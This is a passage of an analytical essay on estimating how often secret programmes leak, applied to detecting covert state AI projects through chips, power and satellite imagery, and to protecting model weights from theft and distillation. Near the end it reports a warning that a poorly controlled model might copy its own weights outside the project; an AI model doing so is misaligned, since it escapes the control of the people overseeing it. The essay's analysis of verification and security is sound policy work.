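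Historians should also estimate separate rates for existence, scale and content. In this invented example, they follow ten programmes for 20 years each.

| Grade of secret | Programmes that leaked it | Average years until the leak | Total years of exposure | Leak hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 8 | 6 | 88 | 9.1% |
| Scale | 4 | 12 | 168 | 2.4% |
| Content | 2 | 15 | 190 | 1.1% |

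Combining all 14 leaks would give a rate of 3.1%, which is wrong for every grade. Even the separate rates need care, because outsiders rarely look for the scale of a programme before they know it exists. A historian could count the years for scale only from the year when existence leaked, but the resulting higher rate would measure how often scale leaks once a programme is known to exist.

### Whether any rate is worth having

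A sceptic will say that all of this is guesswork made to look respectable. A rate describes a group of similar cases, but a network of germ-weapons institutes, a set of false whaling figures and a shipment of warheads to Cuba have little in common. Sorting the best-known Soviet secrets into groups of similar cases would leave one or two in each.

The cases are not independent either. Pasechnik's defection exposed many institutes at once, and the Soviet collapse gave thousands of people a reason to talk in the same few years. Twenty leaks with one common cause provide little more statistical information than one leak. An exposure rate estimated from Cold War cases may also be out of date. Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, argue that access to modern communications makes covert operations more likely to be exposed.

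These are good reasons to distrust any single figure, but forecasters still have to assume a discovery rate, even if they never write it down. A forecaster who gives a hidden programme an even chance of discovery within five years is assuming a hazard of about 13% a year, and one who leaves discovery out is assuming a hazard of zero.

Some formal models also include rates that nobody has measured. Allison and Herzog set one parameter in their model of nuclear proliferation to match the IAEA's target of a roughly 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. They take this to imply that about 10% of undeclared enrichment would go unnoticed. But the target is not a measured success rate, and it applies to material that inspectors already track. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq failed to detect undeclared enrichment plants.

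Stanev and Fetter made better use of rates borrowed from other fields. They had no direct measure of how much stolen nuclear material the police recover, so they looked at other black markets. Estimated recovery rates were 6–16% for heroin, 24–43% for cocaine, and 6–20% for stolen art. They used a range of probabilities based on these figures. The recovery rate for uranium may well differ from the rate for heroin, but readers can see where the numbers came from and replace them.

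A precise figure can mislead people more than an admission of ignorance, as the sceptic says and Aleshin-Guendel and his colleagues would agree. But someone who has to decide how many inspectors to hire still needs an estimate. A forecaster can give a range for one grade of secret and one kind of programme, and say how many undiscovered cases would prove it wrong. If the estimated chance of a leak is 1% to 10% a year, the chance within ten years is anywhere from 10% to 65%, and a good plan has to work at both ends of that range.

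## Whether outsiders would notice a secret state AI project

Historians have no list of past covert AI projects, so forecasters have to start from the rate at which secret germ-weapons institutes, uranium plants and similar projects were discovered, then judge whether an AI project would be easier or harder to find. This matters because several plans for controlling advanced AI work only if governments can find each other's projects.

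### Plans that depend on detection

Some strategists argue that a state close to building an AI far more capable than people would endanger every other state, because it might lose control of the AI or use it against its rivals. The rivals could try to deter it by threatening to sabotage the project, either covertly spoiling its training runs (the long computations that produce a model) or damaging its data centres. Supporters call this mutual assured AI malfunction and compare it to the nuclear standoff, but the threat can't deter a government that expects to keep its project hidden.

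The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the nuclear comparison fails on this point. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other has them. The equivalent warning for AI would be a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, announcing that a launch might have happened. The objection is serious because a government deciding whether to sabotage a project would need to know how capable the project's AI was. In the Soviet cases, outsiders usually found it harder to learn what a programme had achieved than to learn that it existed.

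Deterrence by sabotage also gives states a stronger reason to hide their AI projects. Katz thought American agencies found Soviet missiles partly because Moscow needed others to know about them, and China's newer missile force may be similar. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda 2026) recounts how researchers without access to secret intelligence discovered 320 new Chinese missile silos in 2021, although China had for decades kept only a couple of hundred nuclear weapons. The discovery shows how much outsiders can now see from satellites. But a government that may not mind rivals counting its silos would mind a great deal if they found a project they had threatened to sabotage.

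International agreements depend on detection too. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things for inspectors to check, because the most advanced AI needs so much of it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals and divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping forbidden work at monitored sites, making sure new chips go to those sites, and finding chips hidden elsewhere. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls. Inspectors would then see only the chips that governments chose to show them. Nuclear inspections in Iraq had the same weakness before 1991.

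### Chips, power and buildings

Researchers measure computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 AI chip. A site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, nearly all of which turns into heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts.

Cooling equipment often reveals a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers looks odd from above. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use chillers like those of a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 needs no unusual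 cooling.

The researcher Joshua Clymer built software that looks for data centres in satellite images. In a test, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. But he could test it only on data centres that somebody already knew about, so the sample has the same survivorship bias as the returning bombers. The result is good evidence that the software can find large, ordinary data centres, but much weaker evidence that it could find one a government has tried to disguise.

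Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can mostly find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is hiding them. They do not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also note that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records would be of limited help in finding a secret AI project, because a utility can see that a customer uses a lot of power but not whether the customer is training an AI. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres that use more than 10 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States.

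AI may also come to need less power, as Soviet uranium enrichment did after the switch to centrifuges. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) warns that AIs that now take city-sized data centres to train may later need only the hardware of a university department. An agency still looking for enormous data centres could then miss a secret project.

Using several methods at once improves the odds, but as with Katz's 500 missiles, one good disguise may fool them all.

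### Counting chips that nobody has found

Unlike with Soviet secrets, somebody probably knows how many AI chips there are. Cankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, argues that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all the most advanced chips, can identify every AI chip it has produced. Manufacturers commonly burn an identifier into each chip that records which silicon wafer it came from and where on the wafer it was. TSMC's records would serve the same purpose as the air force's count of the bombers that took off.

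Auditors with such a list could count the chips they had failed to find, but could not tell where those chips were or whether they had broken. The list would also leave out chips from other manufacturers, including China's own. Cankaya expects each government to find it hard to trust records from a company the other controlled.

Outsiders currently have to rely on public sources. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the rest belong to small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million untraced, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

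The bound is useful but weaker than it looks, because it is possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips. A state could run a secret project on chips that one of its own companies openly owns, and those chips would count as traced. The bound therefore holds only if somebody checks that the known owners' chips are where they are supposed to be.

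Smuggling is another way to study chips that outsiders have lost track of. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimated how many got through anyway. Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI put the true number higher, with a median estimate of 660,000 and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power.

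Few people who cite Soviet spies have tried to correct for undetected cases. Epoch AI did this for smuggled computing power, starting from the known cases and estimating how many were missing. The documented cases cover about 45% of the smuggled computing power at the median estimate and less than a fifth at the top of the range. The bottom of the range would mean that investigators have missed almost nothing, which is hard to believe of a black market.

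The known cases also vary enormously in size. One involved 50 chips. In another, Fortune (2026) reports, American prosecutors in March charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro with running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, a $2.5 billion scheme would buy around 80,000 chips, though fewer in practice because servers contain other expensive parts. Missing one scheme of that size would matter more than missing a thousand small ones. Stanev and Fetter had the same worry about stolen uranium.

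C4ADS found the universities' purchases partly through Chinese government records. A military project hiding from foreign governments would be unlikely to leave its contracts where a foreign researcher could read them, so the buyers in this sample are probably the less careful ones. The American think tank CNAS (2025) recommended that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies work together to find out how much chip smuggling there is, where the chips go and who is responsible. These agencies could use secret sources that Epoch AI lacks, but the public might not see the results.

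Smuggled chips may go to an ordinary company that wants to run a chatbot rather than to a covert project. The smuggling figures are good evidence of how easily chips can cross a border unnoticed, but much weaker evidence of whether a state could then run hundreds of thousands of them in secret for years.

### How much research needs a large data centre

A project can do a good deal of its research before it needs a building that a satellite would notice. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Barnett found that researchers had developed around half of the innovations with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable.

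Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the size of the training run. A small secret team could make progress on better methods, but it would probably need a large cluster to find out which ones worked and to build the most capable AI. The Soviet biological weapons programme may be a better guide to such a project than missile silos, because Biopreparat did its research in institutes that looked civilian. Biopreparat needed about 50,000 employees, however, whereas an AI project might need a few hundred researchers.

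Survivorship bias weakens the argument that large secrets get out. At the leak rate Grimes took from the National Security Agency, a secret known to 500 people would have only about a 1% chance of being exposed within five years. At ten times that rate, the chance would still be under 10%. If 20,000 people knew, including builders, engineers and chip suppliers, the chance would be about 34% at Grimes's original rate. The rate for a secret AI project in a police state could be quite different, but the number of people who knew would matter just as much.

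AI may further reduce the number of people who could defect from a secret project, as Pasechnik did. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement comes into force. A secret project might then need fewer human researchers.

On the other hand, a small profession is easier to watch. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people worldwide can now do this kind of research, so a foreign service might notice if some of the best ones took vague government jobs. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made a similar inference in 1942, when he saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. A halt in publishing would be a weaker clue today, because AI companies already keep much of their research to themselves.

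Governments could also try to make leaks more likely. Scher suggests offering whistleblowers anonymity, money, and asylum for themselves and their families. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Another suggestion is to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand an inspection anywhere in another member country at short notice. No country has ever used that right, so nobody knows how well it would work against a government that is hiding something.

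### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The most detailed estimates of what a covert project could achieve come from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down and put nearly all their chips in data centres that both can inspect. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

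They estimate that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started diverting chips a year before the deal and both governments were competent. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes inspectors tracing 98.5% of existing chips through customer records and the size of most data centres.

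Even the low end of the range is twice the size of the site that Koopmanschap and Barten think would be hard to hide. The two estimates are compatible, partly because the chips could be spread across several sites and partly because "unambiguous" is a demanding standard. American officials spent years accusing the Soviet Union of making germ weapons before they had evidence as clear as Pasechnik's testimony.

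The forecasters do not think a project with a hidden 1% would win the race. A commenter on *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, apparently one of the forecasters, says such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The commenter gives the project around a 10% chance of building an AI better than top human experts, undetected, before 2040, and gives the deal itself a roughly 50% chance of collapsing or badly weakening by then.

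That 10% combines the chance that the project stays hidden with the chance that it works fast enough. If outsiders have a 15% chance of finding the project each year, it has about a 20% chance of staying hidden for ten years. If half of the projects that stay hidden are fast enough, about 10% would succeed. But if the true discovery rate is 5% a year, about 60% would stay hidden and 30% would succeed. This error alone would triple the result, even with the same assumptions about chips and algorithms.

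Historical cases could easily produce an error of that size, because unexposed programmes are missing and the public dates of discovery are often late. The forecasters say their team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they are still very uncertain. Before relying on their 10%, a government should ask which past programmes the discovery rate came from, how they got onto the list, and whether the dates show when a rival found out or when the public did.

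The forecasters also argue that a covert project would not be worth attempting with less than a 10% chance of success. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog replied that slowing America down could be a goal in itself, so China might sign the deal and cheat whatever its chances of success. This seems right, and a government may also run a small secret project as insurance against the deal's collapse, which the forecasters consider much more likely than the project's success.

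### What to conclude from seeing nothing

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council suspects that China might hide an AI data centre in a military complex in south-west Beijing. The complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Webster reports no public evidence of an AI project there and says that concealment would explain the lack of evidence.

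Concealment would explain why outsiders have seen no evidence of a project, but so would the lack of one, as it did in Iraq in 2002. The size of the complex and the digging may be reasons for suspicion, but seeing nothing should still make Webster's theory less likely, though how much less is an open question.

Let *p* be the chance, before anyone looks, that a state has a covert AI project, and *d* the chance that outsiders would have seen evidence of it by now if it existed. If there are no false alarms, then

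chance of a project after seeing nothing = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose the chance that a state is running a covert AI project is 10%. Out of 1,000 similar situations, 100 would involve a project and 900 would not. If outsiders had a 90% chance of seeing evidence of a project, they would detect 90 and miss 10. That would leave 910 situations that looked quiet, and 10 of them, or 1.1%, would contain a project. If the chance of seeing evidence were 50%, the figure would be 5.3%, and if it were 20%, the figure would be 8.2%, only slightly below the original 10%.

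Survivorship bias can make forecasters overestimate the chance that outsiders would detect a secret project. A forecaster who studied only exposed programmes might put that chance at 90% when it was really 50%. If he initially thought there was a 10% chance that a project existed, and then saw no sign of one, he would lower his estimate to 1.1% when it should be 5.3%.

*d* also depends on how long the project has been running. If outsiders have a 20% chance per year of noticing it, one year without detection lowers the 10% to 8.2%, three years lower it to 5.4%, and ten lower it to 1.2%. But even after ten years of detecting nothing, outsiders could have little confidence that no project had started last spring, and an AI project might need only a couple of years to produce something dangerous.

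The public can infer less from silence than an intelligence service can. If a rival service has a 90% chance of finding the project and a 30% chance of disclosing what it finds, the public's *d* is 27%. A newspaper reader who has seen nothing should still put the chance of a project at about 7.5%.

The strength of this evidence also depends on the size of the project. A lack of reports may be good evidence that no state has secretly built a cluster of a million chips, but it is almost no evidence against a secret team working with eight chips.

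### False alarms

Outsiders can also see evidence of a project that does not exist. Builders put up a windowless military building with a large power supply, or a shipment of chips disappears because a dealer sold it to a cryptocurrency company. If *f* is the chance of such a false alarm when there is no project, then

chance of a project after an alarm = *pd* / [*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The table keeps *p* at 10% and sets *f* at 10%.

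| Chance of noticing a real project | Chance of a project if nothing appears | Chance of a project after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 20% | 9.0% | 18% |

False alarms barely affect what can be inferred from the absence of an alarm, but they make an alarm much weaker evidence of a real project. Even with a 90% chance of noticing a real project, half of all alarms would be false, so a government that responded to every alarm with sabotage would attack an innocent country half the time. If the chance of a false alarm, *f*, is 10% each year, an innocent country has about a 65% chance of setting off at least one within ten years.

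Reducing false alarms can make an alarm more reliable than improving detection does. With a 50% chance of noticing a real project, cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 2% raises the chance that an alarm is genuine from 36% to 74%. If the false alarm rate stays at 10%, increasing the chance of noticing a real project from 50% to 90% raises the chance that an alarm is genuine from 36% to only 50%.

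Inspectors can tolerate many more false alarms than saboteurs can, because inspectors can visit a suspicious building and find that it is harmless. An accused government can also clear itself if it has kept good records. South Africa's production accounts helped to convince inspectors that it had no more bombs, and a complete list of chips could do the same for a state that could show inspectors every chip it had bought. Under a deterrence scheme without inspections, the government would have to persuade its rivals that a building was empty without letting them inside.

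## Whether a state AI project could keep its models and methods from rivals

If a government openly ran the most advanced AI development, rivals would know the project existed and could probably estimate its scale. The government would need to protect the project's content, meaning the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the methods its researchers used to produce them. In the known Soviet cases, secrecy protected the content of projects better than it hid their existence, but an AI project's content is unusually easy to copy.

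### How likely a government project is

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered who would build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. They assumed this would happen first in the United States, by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model. The participants' median estimates of the chance of a government-led project averaged 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%.

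The participants looked at 35 earlier American innovations. The government led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the past AI developments, so the likelihood that it would lead a future AI project depends heavily on which group that project resembles. Discussion barely changed anyone's estimate.

The 34% includes 14% for a government-led consortium of laboratories and 9% for a single private contractor. Outright nationalisation and a government laboratory got only 4% each. The most likely kinds of state project would therefore start with the companies' staff, software and buildings, and with any spies already on the staff.

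Some American arguments about government control of AI don't depend on whether a government would keep secrets better than a company. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, objects to leaving what he calls a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. On the other side, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that people call for central control in every major technological revolution.

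### Two lessons from the same history

One could argue from Soviet history that a state AI project will leak, because even a police state could not stop Penkovsky or Tolkachev from spying. One could also argue that tight state control works, because the Soviet Union hid its industrial centrifuges for decades.

Suppose a state ran 50 secret weapons projects, and rivals stole the central technical secret of 20 of them within five years, a theft rate of 40%. Ten of these thefts became public, while the other ten are recorded only in the rivals' closed files. Of the 30 projects that kept their secret, five are now known from archives. Someone who counts only the known cases would overestimate the theft rate at 67% (ten of 15), while someone who treats every project without a known theft as secure would underestimate it at 20% (ten of 50).

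The Manhattan Project is a closer match for an American AI project because it was a secret state project in an open country. AI Frontiers puts its peak workforce at nearly 129,000, which would produce about 1.6 leaks in three years at the leak rate Grimes took from the National Security Agency. Historians know of four Soviet spies at Los Alamos alone. A foreign service that looks for sympathisers can evidently get many more leaks than Grimes's rate implies, although people study the Manhattan Project's security partly because it failed.

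General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, largely kept it secret from Germany and from Congress, which he worried would cut off its funding. The same fences and background checks did not keep the secret from the Soviet Union, which had admirers among the project's scientists.

Two spies separately gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, which helped convince the Soviets that the design was not an American trick. They copied it for their first test in 1949. The historian David Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that spying saved them much time, because they checked the stolen information so laboriously. Even a serious leak may therefore speed up a competent rival by only a few years, though in AI a few years could be decisive.

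### One copy of the weights

Soviet officials divided their secrets among many people. Gladyshev ran a plutonium workshop without knowing how much plutonium he was sending on. Tolkachev spent six years photographing documents. Pasechnik could describe Biopreparat's institutes when he went to Britain, but the institutes themselves stayed in the Soviet Union.

Someone who steals a model's weights once gets everything the model can do, even without understanding how it works. The files can run to terabytes, but AI Frontiers points out that anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy them. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes about 2.2 hours. Limiting the data centre's outgoing connection to one megabit per second would stretch that to about three months and give the guards much longer to notice, but it would not stop someone from carrying out a disk.

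Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a study for the American company Gladstone AI, argue that after such a theft the owner loses its lead in training. The owner may even fall behind, because the thief has his own discoveries as well as the stolen ones. But they add that the owner could still get better results from the same model by running it on more chips.

Stolen weights also go out of date. A bomb design from 1945 still worked in 1949, but a model stolen in January might be behind the best ones by the summer. A rival that wanted to keep up would have to steal repeatedly and risk getting caught each time.

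### Methods that fit into a conversation

Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. In their hypothetical example, a thief with such an insight could train a $10 billion model for $1 billion. They say the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used three conceptually simple techniques to make its V3 model more than ten times as efficient.

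The example shows how valuable a simple idea can be, but DeepSeek did not need to steal those three ideas. When a rival could find an idea for itself, stealing it saves only the time the work would have taken. Stolen ideas will matter less if progress depends mostly on building larger clusters of chips than if it depends on a few surprising insights.

Some knowledge is also hard to pass on. Soviet spies sent home about 10,000 pages on the American bomb, but Soviet scientists still had a great deal to do. Even that many pages might not be enough to convey an experienced AI researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running.

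Even so, leaks through conversation are hard to prevent or count. The Soviet system of ledgers and monthly checks could reveal a missing document, but not a chat between two old colleagues. Harris and Harris say they were hearing about companies' confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers with no official role. Such leaks rarely leave a record, so historians would miss nearly all of them.

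### Theft without a defector

Nearly all the Soviet leaks in the literature required an insider or something visible from above, but a hacker abroad may be able to steal an AI project's models and methods without either.

AI Frontiers describes five security levels that RAND, an American research institute, drew up for protecting model weights. They range from level 1, which keeps out hobbyists, to level 5, which would have to withstand a state agency with a thousand or more hackers, spies and saboteurs. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) explains that level 3 can stop criminal gangs but not, reliably, skilled government hackers.

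A state project could protect its weights better by keeping them on computers with no outside connection. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that level 5 rules would apply only to the small groups working directly on the most advanced models, since most staff do not need to read the weights. That would be more manageable than applying the rules to a whole company.

The buildings are a bigger problem. Attackers can sometimes work out what a computer is doing from its electromagnetic emissions, so Harris and Harris want data centres with servers set well back from the walls. They say several teams have studied whether existing data centres could be rebuilt to the necessary standard, and have tentatively concluded that they could not. A government that took over the companies quickly would probably have to use their old buildings for years.

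A rival might also exploit this by sabotaging a secure data centre. The government would then have to stop work or move its models somewhere easier to steal from.

Once a model is in use, a rival can also copy some of its abilities without its weights, through distillation. The rival sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to the leading American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. A government could prevent distillation by keeping its best model away from the public, but the public would then get little direct use from the model.

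The Soviet cases help to estimate only some of these risks. Suppose insiders have a 3% chance per year of giving away the weights, and hackers have an independent 10% chance per year of stealing them over a network. The chance of losing the weights is then 12.7% per year, or about 49% over five years. If isolating the computers cuts the hackers' chance to 1%, the five-year figure falls to about 18%. A forecaster who counted only the 3% insider risk, taken from Soviet history, would get about 14% over five years.

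### How strong the evidence of theft is

Harris and Harris write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies. They interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former government hackers. A former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence agreed with them, and some company insiders had told them in an earlier investigation that states were regularly stealing model weights.

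A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and copy them undetected. The researcher said managers knew about the flaws for months without fixing them. The account is evidence of weak security in at least one company, but it does not show that anyone used the flaws.

Most of the interviewees are anonymous and parts of the text are redacted, so readers can't tell how many of the stories describe the same incident. People worried about security may also have been more willing to talk than people who thought it was adequate. Like a list of famous spies, the interviews are a selected set of cases, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of theft.

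A lack of confirmed thefts would be weak evidence of safety. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing as it would if someone stole a bomb component. The thief would have reason to keep quiet, and the victim might too. One account recommends assuming that China already knows the AI companies' current methods and concentrating on protecting future ones. That is a reasonable assumption for planning a defence, where overestimating the enemy does relatively little harm, but a forecaster should not treat it as an established fact.

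### Spies, cameras and fewer people

AI is also changing how hard it is to recruit and meet a spy. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article by a former CIA officer in the CIA's journal, explains that security services used to need teams of people to follow one suspected spy. They can now store years of camera footage and have AI search it for suspicious journeys or encounters. Facial recognition could identify someone a spy passes in the street within moments.

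Mulligan thinks this surveillance has limits. People drop paper cups every day, and it is hard to tell from camera footage which cup contains a memory card. But a security service can check every cup a known intelligence officer drops, so hiding officers' identities becomes more important.

He nevertheless expects human spies to become more valuable. They can reach computers with no outside connection and help tell genuine intercepted calls from AI-generated fakes. If a state project isolates its weights from the internet, its rivals will have more reason to recruit the people who still have access. Mulligan suggests some AI workers might respond to a recruiter who appealed to their fears about the technology. Most of the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project also acted from conviction.

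Automating the research could reduce the number of people with access to the weights, leaving rivals fewer people to recruit. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of giving the weights to a rival. With 500 people, the chance of a theft is about 39% per year, and with 50 it is about 5%. Mulligan accepts that human spying becomes less valuable overall as fewer people have access to secrets.

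The AI systems that replaced the researchers would also need access to the project's models and methods. Harris and Harris warn that the coding assistants researchers use could give attackers a way in, and that a poorly controlled model might copy its own weights outside the project. A forecaster who counts only the people with access would miss both risks.

China is trying to stop its experts from leaving with what they know. Since early 2026 it has restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report that InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, summarised in September. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need permission to travel abroad. One motive for these restrictions was the fear that Western companies were poaching talent. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports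 that new rules, which took effect on 15 September, allow exit bans on people suspected of breaking technology trade rules in ways that may threaten industrial or technological security.

Soviet travel rules were strict too, yet Pasechnik got permission to visit France and defected there. His escape does not show that such rules are useless, because historians know which scientists got out but not how many others would have defected if they had been allowed to travel. A travel ban also cannot stop hackers, or employees who talk to foreign recruiters inside the country.

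Future leaks will also be harder to count because AI makes false ones easier to produce. Mulligan describes how an informer could use an AI on his own computer to invent plausible reports and forge documents to match. The KGB officers who wrote about the invented spy "Perseus" had to make up the story themselves.

### Making the forecast

A forecaster can reduce these problems by making the assumptions explicit. The example here is an American government consortium with an isolated data centre.

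1. **Name the secret and its grade.** "AI secrets" is too vague, because some will leak almost at once. The forecast here concerns content: a complete, usable copy of the weights of the consortium's best model.
2. **Name the adversary.** The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany but not from the Soviet Union. Here the adversary is China's intelligence services, so a theft counts even if the public never hears about it.
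3. **Fix the period.** The forecast runs for three years from the day the government takes control. Models that China had already stolen from the companies do not count, but a spy who was already in place does if he steals a new one.
4. **Give a range that covers every route.** Suppose the forecaster thinks insiders, hackers and other thieves together have between a 5% and a 40% chance per year. Over three years, that gives a range from 14% to 78%. The range is wide because nobody has a good count of similar cases.
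5. **Say which missing cases would move it.** Suppose ten comparable projects turned up that had each run for three years without a theft. If the true rate were 10% per year, there would be only about a 4% chance of getting through those 30 years without one. The forecaster should then lower the top of the yearly range from 40% to about 10%, and the three-year maximum to 27%. But if half of all thefts stay secret, 30 years without a known theft are compatible with a rate of about 20%, and the maximum is 49%. If opened intelligence files instead revealed six thefts in those 30 years, the 5% at the bottom of the range would be very hard to defend, because it implies only one or two.
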